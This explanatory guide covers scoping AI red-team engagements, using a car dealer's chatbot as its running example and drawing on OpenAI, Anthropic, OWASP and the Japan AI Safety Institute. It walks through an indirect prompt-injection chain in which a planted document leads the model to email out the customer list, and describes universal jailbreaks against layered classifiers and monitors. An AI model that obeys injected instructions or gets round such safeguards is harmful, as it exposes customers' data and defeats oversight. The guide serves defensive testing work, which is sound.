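# Scoping an AI red-team engagement at the model, system and socio-technical levels

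## What a red-team scope fixes, and the three levels of an AI application

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system with its owner's consent to find failures before outsiders do. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a table-top simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The paper follows it through the RAND Corporation's Cold War exercises to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. AI developers borrowed the word from computer security, and it spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

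A common target today is the LLM application, a product that combines a large language model with other software, data and an interface for a stated purpose. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. Suppose a car dealer's website has an LLM application that answers questions about stock and books test drives, and the dealer asks a security firm to "test our chatbot". The firm could interpret this request in at least three ways. It could test the language model, which the dealer rents from an AI company, by sending hostile prompts directly to that company's programming interface. It could test the whole product, which is the model together with the dealer's instructions, the stock database, the content filter and the booking tool. Or it could test the product's effect on customers, such as how many leave the chat convinced that the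 dealer has promised them a discount.

The dealer can infer little about the other levels from a clean result on one. The model may refuse every hostile prompt while the search component leaks one customer's finance file to another before the model has produced any text. The product may withstand a week of attacks because its filter catches the crude ones, yet the same model may fail when text reaches it by an unfiltered path, such as an uploaded document. The model and the product may both work as designed while customers misread a correct answer. What counts as a failure also depends on the context. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives price quotes from a car dealer's chatbot as an example of output that would be unacceptable in its context. The same quotes from a general-purpose assistant would not be a concern.

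### What the parties agree in writing

A red-team engagement is an agreed, bounded exercise in which testers look for failures by acting as adversaries or as users who come to harm. The definition includes users because many failures need no attacker. The customer with the imaginary discount, for example, asked an ordinary question. The scope is the written agreement on the target, questions, access, time, exclusions and what counts as a failure. The rules of engagement are the part of the scope that sets out how testers may act, when they must stop and whom they must tell.

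The scope depends on a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, to whom and for what purpose. For the dealer, one threat model describes a bargain hunter with a web browser who wants a quote the dealer will have to honor. Another describes a thief who can upload documents and wants the customer list. These threat models call for different tests, so it helps if the parties write the threat model before they negotiate days and fees.

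Every scope makes six decisions, including the scopes whose authors never noticed that they were making them:

1. Target: which components, in which version and configuration. OWASP advises testers to use the model versions, prompts, tools and permissions of the live product. A test on a copy with a different filter is a test of the copy.
2. Question: what the client wants to know. "Can a customer get at another customer's data?" needs a single success for an answer. "How often does the chatbot insult people?" needs a rate.
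3. Access: what the testers may see and touch, from no inside knowledge (black-box) through partial (grey-box) to full (white-box). The scope has to give this for each part, since a tester may have every line of the dealer's code and no view at all into the rented model.
4. Time: the time box, meaning the fixed dates and the fixed amount of tester effort.
5. Exclusions: the components, methods, kinds of harm or groups of people that the scope places off limits. The dealer cannot, for example, authorise an attack on the AI company's servers.
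6. Failure criteria: which result counts as a failure, and after how many attempts.

Failure criteria come last in the list but need careful thought. Many testers start from a ready-made collection of hostile prompts, which partly determines what they count as failure. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate such collections, and compared four well-known ones. In AdvBench, which contains 500 adversarial strings, harm means a breach of the model's own safety constraints. HarmBench uses a standard list of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm. In HH-RLHF, harm is whatever human raters judged to be the worse answer. A team that uses one of these collections also adopts its definition of failure, and none of these definitions fits the dealer's unauthorised discount well.

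A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so OWASP wants testers to report how often an attack reproduces instead of a single pass or fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the defined failure, which can't be interpreted without knowing how many attempts an attacker is allowed. An attack that works in 1% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. The dealer might accept that risk for rude answers but should not accept it for the finance files, and OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they were rarely observed.

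### The three levels

The target is the decision on which the other five depend, and a division of the application into three levels helps to describe it.

The model level covers the foundation model itself and the behaviour it has in any application. One failure at this level is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to prevent a harmful output or action. Another failure is prejudice acquired in training, which the dealer would get along with the model it rents. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite experiments by Hofmann and others in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English.

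The system level is the software around the model, such as instructions, filters, document search, tools, permissions and logs. The first failure to look for is the finance file that reaches the wrong customer. OWASP counts this as a failure even if the model then declines to use the file, because the data has already crossed the boundary that should have held it. The second is a tool with no access control of its own. If only a sentence in the chatbot's instructions stops it from cancelling other people's bookings, anyone who persuades the model to ignore that sentence can cancel them. OWASP therefore recommends sending crafted requests directly to the access control behind the tool, bypassing the language model.

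The socio-technical level covers the users, staff, affected people, procedures and laws surrounding the application. At this level, the customer may leave with a false belief about the price, or a sales clerk who has to approve the chatbot's actions may be approving them without reading after forty requests in an afternoon. OWASP lists this approval fatigue, along with false urgency and deliberate confusion, as things to test in systems that act on their own.

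### Where the wording comes from, and the missing standard

The three-part wording appears in a draft guideline for AI red teaming that circulates online in Korean and English. Its table of attack surfaces describes the model level as "vulnerabilities inherent to the AI model itself", the system level as "vulnerabilities in infrastructure, APIs, data pipelines, and tool integrations", and the socio-technical level as "risks from AI-human-society interactions". Its examples include jailbreaks and prompt injection at the model level, poisoned document collections and abused tools at the system level, and deepfakes, disinformation and amplified bias at the socio-technical level.

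The draft is presented as an international guideline, but no standards body has issued it. Software agents seem to have compiled a good part of it, since its survey of new attacks is credited to an "attack-researcher agent" and it describes a pipeline of collaborating agents. It also gives the size of its glossary as 172, 191 and 211 terms in different places. A client can adopt the three levels as a handy vocabulary, but they have no authority as a standard.

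There is also no international standard on red teaming yet that could replace the draft. ISO and IEC, which issue joint standards for information technology, are working on a numbered series, 42119, titled *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is an overview of testing published in November 2025. Part 7 covers red teaming. According to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, part 7 will offer guidance for all types of AI systems on terms, risks and attack vectors, planning and carrying out an assessment, and reporting the findings. The entry gives 15 April 2025 as the project's registration date. In late August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's page for the same project, still listed it as an approved work item (AWI).

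Part 8 covers the quality of generative systems that take text prompts and return text. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. In June 2026 the entry for part 8, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, listed it at the same registration stage and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. The entry's abstract describes part 8 as building on part 7, which is also unfinished.

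The online guideline cites numbered annexes of part 7 and projects its alignment with that part at about 85%. Nobody has published part 7, so an outsider cannot check that figure. A car dealer who finds "aligned with ISO/IEC 42119-7" in a security firm's proposal should ask which draft the firm means and who has seen it.

### Other ways to divide the same application

Without a standard, the parties can choose among several divisions, and each is finest where its makers do most of their work.

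Majumdar and colleagues use two levels. The micro level is the model, and the macro level is everything else, across seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. They argue that current practice looks for flaws in models and neglects what happens when models meet software, users and institutions. They base this on the history of the field and experience in cybersecurity, and do not measure how much more a macro-level team would find. Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues with 22 people who build prompt collections for a living support this view. They conclude that these practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. But people in this job are the most likely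 to have that habit, and a sample of 22 is too small to show how common it is elsewhere.

Security engineers divide the technical side into more parts. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has four areas: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. For applications that search documents, OWASP's testing guide lists five layers, from where files enter to where the answer leaves.

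Two schemes from 2023 research on auditing and evaluation divide the work differently. For language models, Jakob Mökander, Luciano Floridi and their co-authors proposed governance audits of the company that develops the model, audits of the model before its release, and audits of the applications that others build on it. Laura Weidinger and co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation. The first is capability, meaning what the system and its technical parts do in isolation. The second is human interaction, which covers what happens to the people who use the system. The outermost is systemic impact, the effect on society, the economy and the environment.

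| Scheme | The model | The software around it | People, organisations, society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online draft guideline | Model level | System level | Socio-technical level |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Micro level | Macro level | Macro level |
| OWASP, four areas | Model evaluation | Implementation testing; infrastructure assessment | Runtime behaviour analysis, in part |
| Mökander, Floridi and co-authors | Model audit | Application audit | Governance audit for the developer; application audit for effects on users |
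| Weidinger and co-authors | Capability | Capability | Human interaction; systemic impact |

The placements in the table are approximate because the schemes divide different things. Majumdar's macro level covers a period of time, most of which has passed by the time a dealer has a chatbot to test. A red team can attack a live booking tool, but it can only ask questions about the earlier decision to approve it. Mökander and Floridi's governance layer concerns an organisation, so the evidence would come more from documents and interviews than from attacks. The three levels suit an engagement against a deployed application because testers can examine something at each level during the time box. They also separate the rented model from the dealer's own code, which Weidinger's capability layer combines. This separation is useful because the dealer can repair only the code.

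### Indirect prompt injection as a hard case

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result rather than from the person in the chat. The draft guideline places both forms at the model level. Its example of the indirect form is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant through which a malicious email could extract sensitive data automatically.

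This classification is reasonable because the attack depends on a weakness in the model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

But suppose the dealer's chatbot also serves the sales staff and uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. A thief could start such an attack by uploading a valuation report for a used car with an instruction hidden in it. The upload service extracts the text and the index stores it. Days later, a sales clerk asks about similar cars, the search component returns the passage containing the instruction, and the application pastes it into the prompt without marking it as text from an outsider. The model follows the instruction and calls the email tool, which accepts any recipient.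 The application asks the clerk to approve the action, and the clerk clicks to approve it.

The theft of the customer list required all of these conditions. It would have failed if the model had ignored the instruction, if the email tool had been restricted to the dealer's own addresses, or if the clerk had had time to read. The cause therefore lies at all three levels. Classifying the attack as a model problem means asking the AI company to fix it, and the dealer has less influence over that company than over any other party involved.

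The draft guideline is inconsistent about which level a test belongs to. A later table replaces the three levels with model, application and system, and lists a test of indirect injection through a PDF under application, although its code number still marks it as a model test. The draft also places bias at the socio-technical level, yet the dialect experiments by Hofmann and others needed only models and prompts.

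OWASP's test procedure avoids the problem by testing each step of the route in order. The tester puts a harmless test instruction into a document, loads it through the real upload path, and checks first that the search returns it and then whether the model acts on it. If the attack fails, the tester knows where it stopped. Pasting the same text into the chat window tests only the model, not the upload service, the index or the search. OWASP adds that in the indirect form the attacker is usually someone other than the current user, so the likelihood of an attack depends on who can alter the data unnoticed.

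So the levels do not sort findings by cause, and a report that only assigns each finding a level will send some repairs to the wrong team. It is more useful to record where the attack came in, which parts let it through and who was affected. The levels are good for exposing gaps in a plan. The parties go through them one at a time and write down what the testers will examine at each level and how thoroughly, or that they will examine nothing there. OWASP also wants the final report to list untested areas, and it treats an untested path for incoming documents as a finding in its own right. A dealer with money for two weeks of testing might reasonably spend all of it on the search component and the tools. The scope would then state that nobody would test the rented model or watch a customer use the chatbot, so the dealer could not later read the report as an assessment of either.

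The levels do not determine how to divide the testing effort. For a simple chatbot, the draft guideline suggests putting 60% of the testing into the model, 25% into the application, 10% into the system and 5% into attacks that cross levels. For a system that uses tools on its own, the split is 25%, 15%, 50% and 10%. The shift towards the system is sensible, since tools give an attacker more to break. But the guideline gives no data to support these figures, and its table has no column for the socio-technical level, so a security firm could follow it fully without speaking to a customer.

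## Choosing the model version and the testers' access in OpenAI's external tests

After a client and its testers agree on which levels to examine, they have to choose which version of the application the testers will attack and how much of its internals they may see. These choices affect each other. For example, switching off the car dealer's content filter changes the target and also lets the testers see more of the model behind it.

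AI developers face the same choice before a release, while the model and its safeguards are still changing. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI handled it in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper from November 2024. Outside testers might receive a pre-release model with no safeguards added, a pre-release model with some of them, a pre-release model with safeguards both inside and around it, or the released product. The paper describes past practice, but its list is still useful for sorting newer tests.

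### What a finding on each version shows

Testing a model without safeguards helps show what it can do. If testers get a workable fraud plan from it, the model can produce one, and only the safeguards will keep the public from getting it. The result doesn't show that a user of the finished product could get the plan. Failure to get the plan doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability. Ahmad and colleagues warn that before post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions well, a model is harder to use and may not show its full abilities.

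A model version with partial safeguards usually refuses some requests, but the filters around it are unfinished. A jailbreak of this version shows that the model's own refusals can fail. It doesn't show whether the harmful answer would reach a user, because that depends on filters the testers have not attacked. The dealer's nearest equivalent is a test of the rented model alone.

An attack on a pre-release version with both kinds of safeguard has to get past both the model's own safeguards and the filters, so a success is a serious warning about the product to be released. But Ahmad and colleagues note that this version may lack the live service's policy enforcement, detection and response. For example, an attacker who needs three hundred failed attempts to develop a working jailbreak would succeed in the pre-release test, but on the live service the company might close the account after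 the first fifty.

Testing the released product covers what customers use, including its tools and account bans, but it finds problems only after the public has the product. If testers find no problems, they also can't tell which safeguard stopped them, because a good filter can block every request even when the model would have complied.

No version is best for all purposes, so the parties should first choose the question they want to answer. Testers need a version with the safeguards off to find out whether the model could help a fraudster at all. If the question is whether a fraudster can get help from the product, they should test the product itself or a staging copy that matches it. In either case, the report should list the version, the date and the safeguards that were on, because developers keep changing models and systems after release.

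The interface also affects which failures testers can find. OpenAI has given testers direct programming access, the consumer product and special platforms that show several answers side by side. Programming access allows thousands of automated attempts, while the consumer product is closer to how people normally use the model. Some failures appear in only one interface. When testers spoke with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer aloud, they found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, which they could not have discovered through text alone.

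### The government tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product operates a remote web browser, runs code and can read files from services the user connects, such as Google Drive. Two government bodies tested it, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the public information about the results comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. NIST, the US standards agency, confirms the American work in outline. AISI confirms the British work in outline in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and says there that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The detailed findings are still OpenAI's account of tests on its own product.

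CAISI looked for security faults in the product. Early access helped its team understand how the parts fitted together, and the team later attacked the released system. In July it found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

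At first CAISI thought nobody could exploit these faults, because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the full chain worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day. This case shows the risk of a narrow scope, since a team restricted to ordinary software faults would have reported two apparently harmless bugs, and one restricted to the model would not have found them.

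AISI instead wanted to know whether a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests, could defeat OpenAI's layered safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests. Outside the model, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI model, the monitor, judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban the user's account.

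According to OpenAI, AISI received several things that an ordinary user does not have:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- "helpful-only" versions of the model, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails;
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before it reaches a verdict;
- test configurations with particular safeguards switched off, and with account bans disabled.

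The testers could read the monitor's reasoning, so they could see why an attempt had failed. They could also examine one safeguard by itself while another was off. Because OpenAI had disabled bans, they could continue after an attempt that would have gotten an outsider's account banned.

AISI's work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI dates CAISI's work to July. It gives no tester hours for either organization, so outsiders can't work out how much effort each finding took. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model and the classifier separately would have missed these faults, because both could work correctly while content bypassed moderation.

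For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI counts seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. The early rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards, but the findings were still relevant because all seven attacks could later be reproduced on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them and, when it published the system card, still planned to send the updated system back to AISI for another test. The seven attacks are therefore good evidence of weaknesses in the prototypes, but the released product could have fewer or more.

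Towards the end of testing, by OpenAI's account, universal attacks needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably attract attention and lose the account. AISI's testers worked with bans disabled, so their tests could not confirm this. Some separate evidence comes from two days of red-team traffic that OpenAI sent through its enforcement process. Its staff reviewed and banned the account of every tester active in that period. However, catching known attackers in two days of traffic is much easier than catching one patient attacker among millions of customers.

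### Comparing the results of different testers

Other teams tested ChatGPT agent with less access or less time. Sixteen experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks through some layers of defence but not all.

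The difference between AISI's seven universal attacks and FAR.AI's three partial ones doesn't show that access helped, because AISI also had months instead of two weeks, a different team and several earlier versions to practise on. A fair comparison would need two similar teams with the same hours and the same version, only one of them with the inside information.

Scores for separate safeguards are also easy to misuse. On difficult prompts from the biosafety experts, the model's training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time. The biology classifier caught 96.0% of the biology-related content in its test, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a separate test. If the layers failed independently, the classifier and monitor together would miss about 20% of the model's unsafe answers (1 − 0.960 × 0.838), and about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would succeed (0.121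 × 0.196).

But that figure would be worthless. The three scores come from different sets of material, and the monitor's set included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of it. More importantly, an attacker looks for prompts that get past every layer, so the failures are unlikely to be independent. Testers can measure how often the whole system fails only by attacking all the layers together.

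Testers can answer some questions without inside access. To see whether ChatGPT agent would help a novice, OpenAI had contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology take quizzes on producing two biological agents. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and another with ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it for one biological agent, and 37.8% and 36.9% for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but the study could have missed a small benefit. The participants used a version with safeguards, so the result applies to the protected product, and a novice with a jailbroken copy might have done better.

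### Safeguards on and off in the tests of 2026

By 2026, developers and testers were reporting results for several configurations of the same model, sometimes in one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak scores for the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI states that the scores measure only one layer of protection. The tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for minors in place. A car dealer who rents such a model can use the jailbreak scores as evidence about the model, but not about the dealer's own filter.

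GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is the clearest case for testing more than one version. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) several variants built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model). One had the biological classifiers around the model disabled, another had no biological safeguards in or around the model, and others had the full set of safeguards used in production.

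SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. One group of test prompts asked for help evading screening. Every variant with production safeguards always refused these prompts, while an early variant with only the outer classifiers disabled rarely did.

Testing only the production version would have given GPT-6.2 Astra a clean result on these prompts. That result would have been accurate, but it would have hidden that the protection depended almost entirely on the classifiers. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had themselves refused requests in this configuration. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the set. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the public record offers, because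 the model stayed the same while the safeguards changed. However, it compares versions of the target, not testers with different levels of knowledge.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by contrast, tested only with the cyber safeguards disabled. The target was a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public deployment. The results are useful to a government that wants to know what a stolen or jailbroken model could do, but they would be a poor estimate of what a subscriber can get the product to do.

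The scope should reserve some time, and the same access, for a second test after repairs, so that the client can find out whether they worked. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI test of another OpenAI model, in which experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

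### Three meanings of grey-box

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box summarise access poorly. Black-box and white-box are fairly clear. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a black-box auditor can only query the system, while a white-box auditor can also access its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Grey-box is less clear because people use it in at least three different ways.

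Model researchers use the term to mean partial technical access to the model. A tester might see output probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each possible next word is. These can reveal that the model nearly complied with a request it refused, which the visible text would not show, but they contain no information about the dealer's booking tool.

In penetration testing, the older practice of breaking into computer systems with permission, grey-box usually means that testers start with some of an insider's knowledge. The dealer might give them a customer login, the chatbot's system instructions and a diagram of the software, but no access to the language model's internals. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, data, deployment details and internal test results "outside-the-box access". The term is clumsy, but it avoids treating a design document as a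 partial view of the model.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026) uses "grey-box" in a third sense in a paper from Chile, *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*. He proposes two stages of testing for companies like the dealer, which rent a model and have no power to inspect it or its maker. The black-box stage tests the model's general behaviour with automated conversations and scores the severity of each problem. The grey-box stage tests the application with knowledge of the client's rules, users, business and known risks. In this sense, testers can do a grey-box evaluation while the model's weights, design and training data all stay hidden.

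The proposal separates severity from risk. A model's tendency to invent facts has a general severity, but the risk is different in a hospital and in a car showroom. For the dealer, Pinacho-Davidson's second stage would check answers against the price list and warranty terms, assess which customers are likely to act on a mistake, and test whether the search component retrieves the right documents. He wants the application to produce a digitally signed record of how it reached each relevant answer, so that an auditor can reconstruct it.

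This is a sensible approach to the part of the application that a client controls, but it is only a proposal. Pinacho-Davidson reports no trial that shows whether it finds more problems. One of its rules would also suit some threat models better than others. He treats harmful behaviour in ordinary conversation as more severe than behaviour that takes deliberate manipulation to produce. That makes sense when the user is a confused customer. But a thief who wants the dealer's customer list would set out to manipulate the system, and the difficulty of doing so protects the dealer only if the thief gives up.

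Under a contract that promises "a grey-box test", testers could get output probabilities, a login with a diagram, or a long talk with the sales manager. It is safer for the contract to list each item, as the table does for the dealer's chatbot.

| Access item | Model level | System level | Socio-technical level | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | Model's behaviour as the product lets it through | Whole route from question to answer | What customers actually see | Dealer |
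| Direct programming access to the model | Refusals and bias without the dealer's additions | Little | Little | AI company, perhaps through the dealer's contract |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the filters work without the model's help | How much harm the safeguards prevent | AI company |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to another answer | Little | None | AI company |
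| Weights and activations | Stronger attacks and study of causes | Little | None | AI company |
| System instructions, permissions and design documents | Which instructions the model must follow | Where one component trusts another | Which steps depend on staff | Dealer |
| Filter scores and monitor reasoning | Little | Why a filter passed or blocked something | Little | Whoever runs the filter |
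| Switches for single safeguards | Refusals without outside help | Each filter by itself | Whether staff catch what a filter misses | Whoever runs each safeguard |
| Several accounts with different rights | Little | Whether one customer can reach another's files | What a dishonest employee could do | Dealer |
| User profiles, business rules and complaints | Which requests to try | Which errors matter | Who may come to harm | Dealer |
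| Time with customers and staff | None | Where people work around the software | Whether people misread answers or approve blindly | Dealer, with those people's consent |

The last column is often decisive. The dealer cannot hand over the weights of a model it rents, but it can provide most of the items that matter at the system and socio-technical levels, and many of them take little effort to share. A security firm that calls its test black-box because the model is closed may lack a design document that the dealer would have sent on request.

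### How much access to grant

The practical argument for more access is that expensive testers spend less time guessing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the same two government bodies versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with design details, known vulnerabilities, policy text and live scores from its classifiers. The testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. Anthropic concludes that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries.

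The examples make this plausible, and Casper and colleagues reach a similar view in their research, arguing that white-box access permits stronger attacks and that documents help auditors design better-aimed tests. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI accounts, well-informed testers found serious faults. But neither account includes a second team that worked without the extra access, so it is unknown how many of those faults an uninformed team would have found in the same time.

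The main argument for giving testers less access is realism. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, argues that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditors query the same version that users get, with the same safeguards on. The paper also treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, so it gives little support to a client who wants to offer nothing more. OpenAI accepts that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find without AISI's access and expertise.

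That is a reason to rate such a finding carefully, but a poor reason to avoid it. Real attackers may have months where the testers have two weeks, and a former employee may already know the design. To check how realistic an attack is, testers who found a fault with inside help can try it again from an ordinary account with every safeguard on, and record what an outsider would have needed to know. Testers partly did this with the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent, which they carried over from an older model and its safeguards to early versions of the product. If the repeated attack fails, the client has still learned that one layer is weak.

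Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Ahmad and colleagues add that leaked details of an unknown jailbreak can help criminals, and that early access can give testers with research or business interests an unfair advantage. These are strong reasons to guard weights and working attacks, but they apply much less to the dealer's system instructions, which a determined customer may be able to extract from the chatbot anyway.

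Special versions also cost money. According to Ahmad and colleagues, models without safeguards may not exist by default and can require separate technical work. A client with a small budget would be wrong to spend it on a helpful-only model when the open question is whether customers can read each other's finance files.

For most deployed applications, then, it is better to give testers generous access to the parts the client owns and only ordinary access to the parts it rents. The dealer's testers could spend the first day as customers, without seeing any documents, to learn what an outsider can discover. They could then read the documents and spend the remaining time on the weak points, repeating each successful attack from a customer account. Testing the rented model more deeply makes sense if the result might lead the dealer to change supplier.

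Testers can also lose access that depends on somebody else. AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports in autumn 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A minister then said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but conceded that a country relying on others' technology can't count on permanent access. The dealer faces a more ordinary version of this risk. Its testers will send hostile prompts through an account at the AI company, whose enforcement staff may close the account on the first morning unless the dealer gets permission beforehand.

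## Drawing the boundary of a document-answering application in Japan's official guide

OpenAI could give its testers special versions of ChatGPT agent because it controlled both the model and the software around it. The car dealer rents its model and adds its own documents, so its testers first have to find out what the application consists of and who controls each part. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body separate from the UK's AISI, gives detailed instructions for this work in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025).

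The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of its red-teaming guide in September 2024. For version 1.10, dated 31 March 2025, it tested a RAG application and added what it had learned. That version was still the latest in early August 2026 on the guide's official page, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024), where the institute promises further revisions. A companion guide on which qualities to evaluate, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), reached version 1.20 in July 2026. The red-teaming guide takes its list of values from the companion guide, so a client should check that list in version 1.20.

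### One question's route through the application

Suppose a sales clerk asks the dealer's chatbot whether the warranty on a used hatchback covers the battery. The answer can't come from the model's training, because the warranty is the dealer's own document. With RAG, the system looks up the document before the model answers.

Before anyone asks a question, the application splits the dealer's documents into short passages and stores them in an index. When the clerk sends the question through the interface, an input filter checks it for banned words and known attacks. The application then retrieves from the index, say, the three passages that best match the question. It joins them to the dealer's standing instructions and the clerk's question, and sends the whole text to the model. The model writes an answer, an output filter checks it, and the clerk reads it on the screen. The logs keep a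 copy of the exchange.

An attacker can try something different at each step, and the steps have different owners. The table lists the components of the dealer's chatbot, with a reasonable scope decision for each.

| Component | What an attacker could try | Owner | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Use a stolen or borrowed login | Dealer | Yes, with test accounts only |
| Interface | Send requests that the screen would not allow | Dealer | Yes |
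| Input filter | Disguise forbidden text, for example by encoding it | Dealer or a filter supplier | Yes, if the supplier agrees |
| Document search and index | Plant a false document, or retrieve a file the clerk may not read | Dealer, perhaps with a hosting company | Yes, including the upload path, but not the host's servers |
| Model | Override or extract the dealer's instructions | AI company | Only through ordinary access and within the company's terms |
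| Output filter | Get forbidden content through in disguise | Dealer or a filter supplier | Yes, if the supplier agrees |
| Logs | Read personal data in stored conversations | Dealer | Yes |

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants testers to examine the whole system, so the model has to be switched on during the test, even though the dealer might want to leave it out because the AI company has already tested it. The institute discusses logs mainly as evidence for the testers, but logs also belong in the inventory as a target, since they may contain the same customer data that the filters are supposed to protect.

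### The planning steps

Planning starts with the testers getting the system and network diagrams and tracing where the model's input comes from and where its output goes. They record whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the company's own work. An application may contain several models, for example one that writes search queries, one that answers and one that inspects the answers. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants a separate entry for each model.

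The next step is to establish the usage pattern, which covers what happens to the model's output, what the model reads and how it learns, because these affect how much damage an attack can do. A malicious database command in the output could delete bookings if the dealer's application runs the output as a query, but it only appears as text if the application just shows the output to a clerk. A model that learns from users' conversations also gives attackers a way to corrupt its later answers.

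The "Detailed Explanation Document", an annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), lists 24 items to collect for these two steps. They include the system instructions, the existing filters, the limits on the programming interface and the results of red-team tests by other organisations. A security firm could send this list to the dealer before quoting a price.

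The testers then choose black-, grey- or white-box access separately for each component, though they can usually test a rented commercial model only as a black box. They also choose how far they must go to prove a fault, which the institute calls the confirmation level. They might only point out that an attack looks possible, collect evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out.

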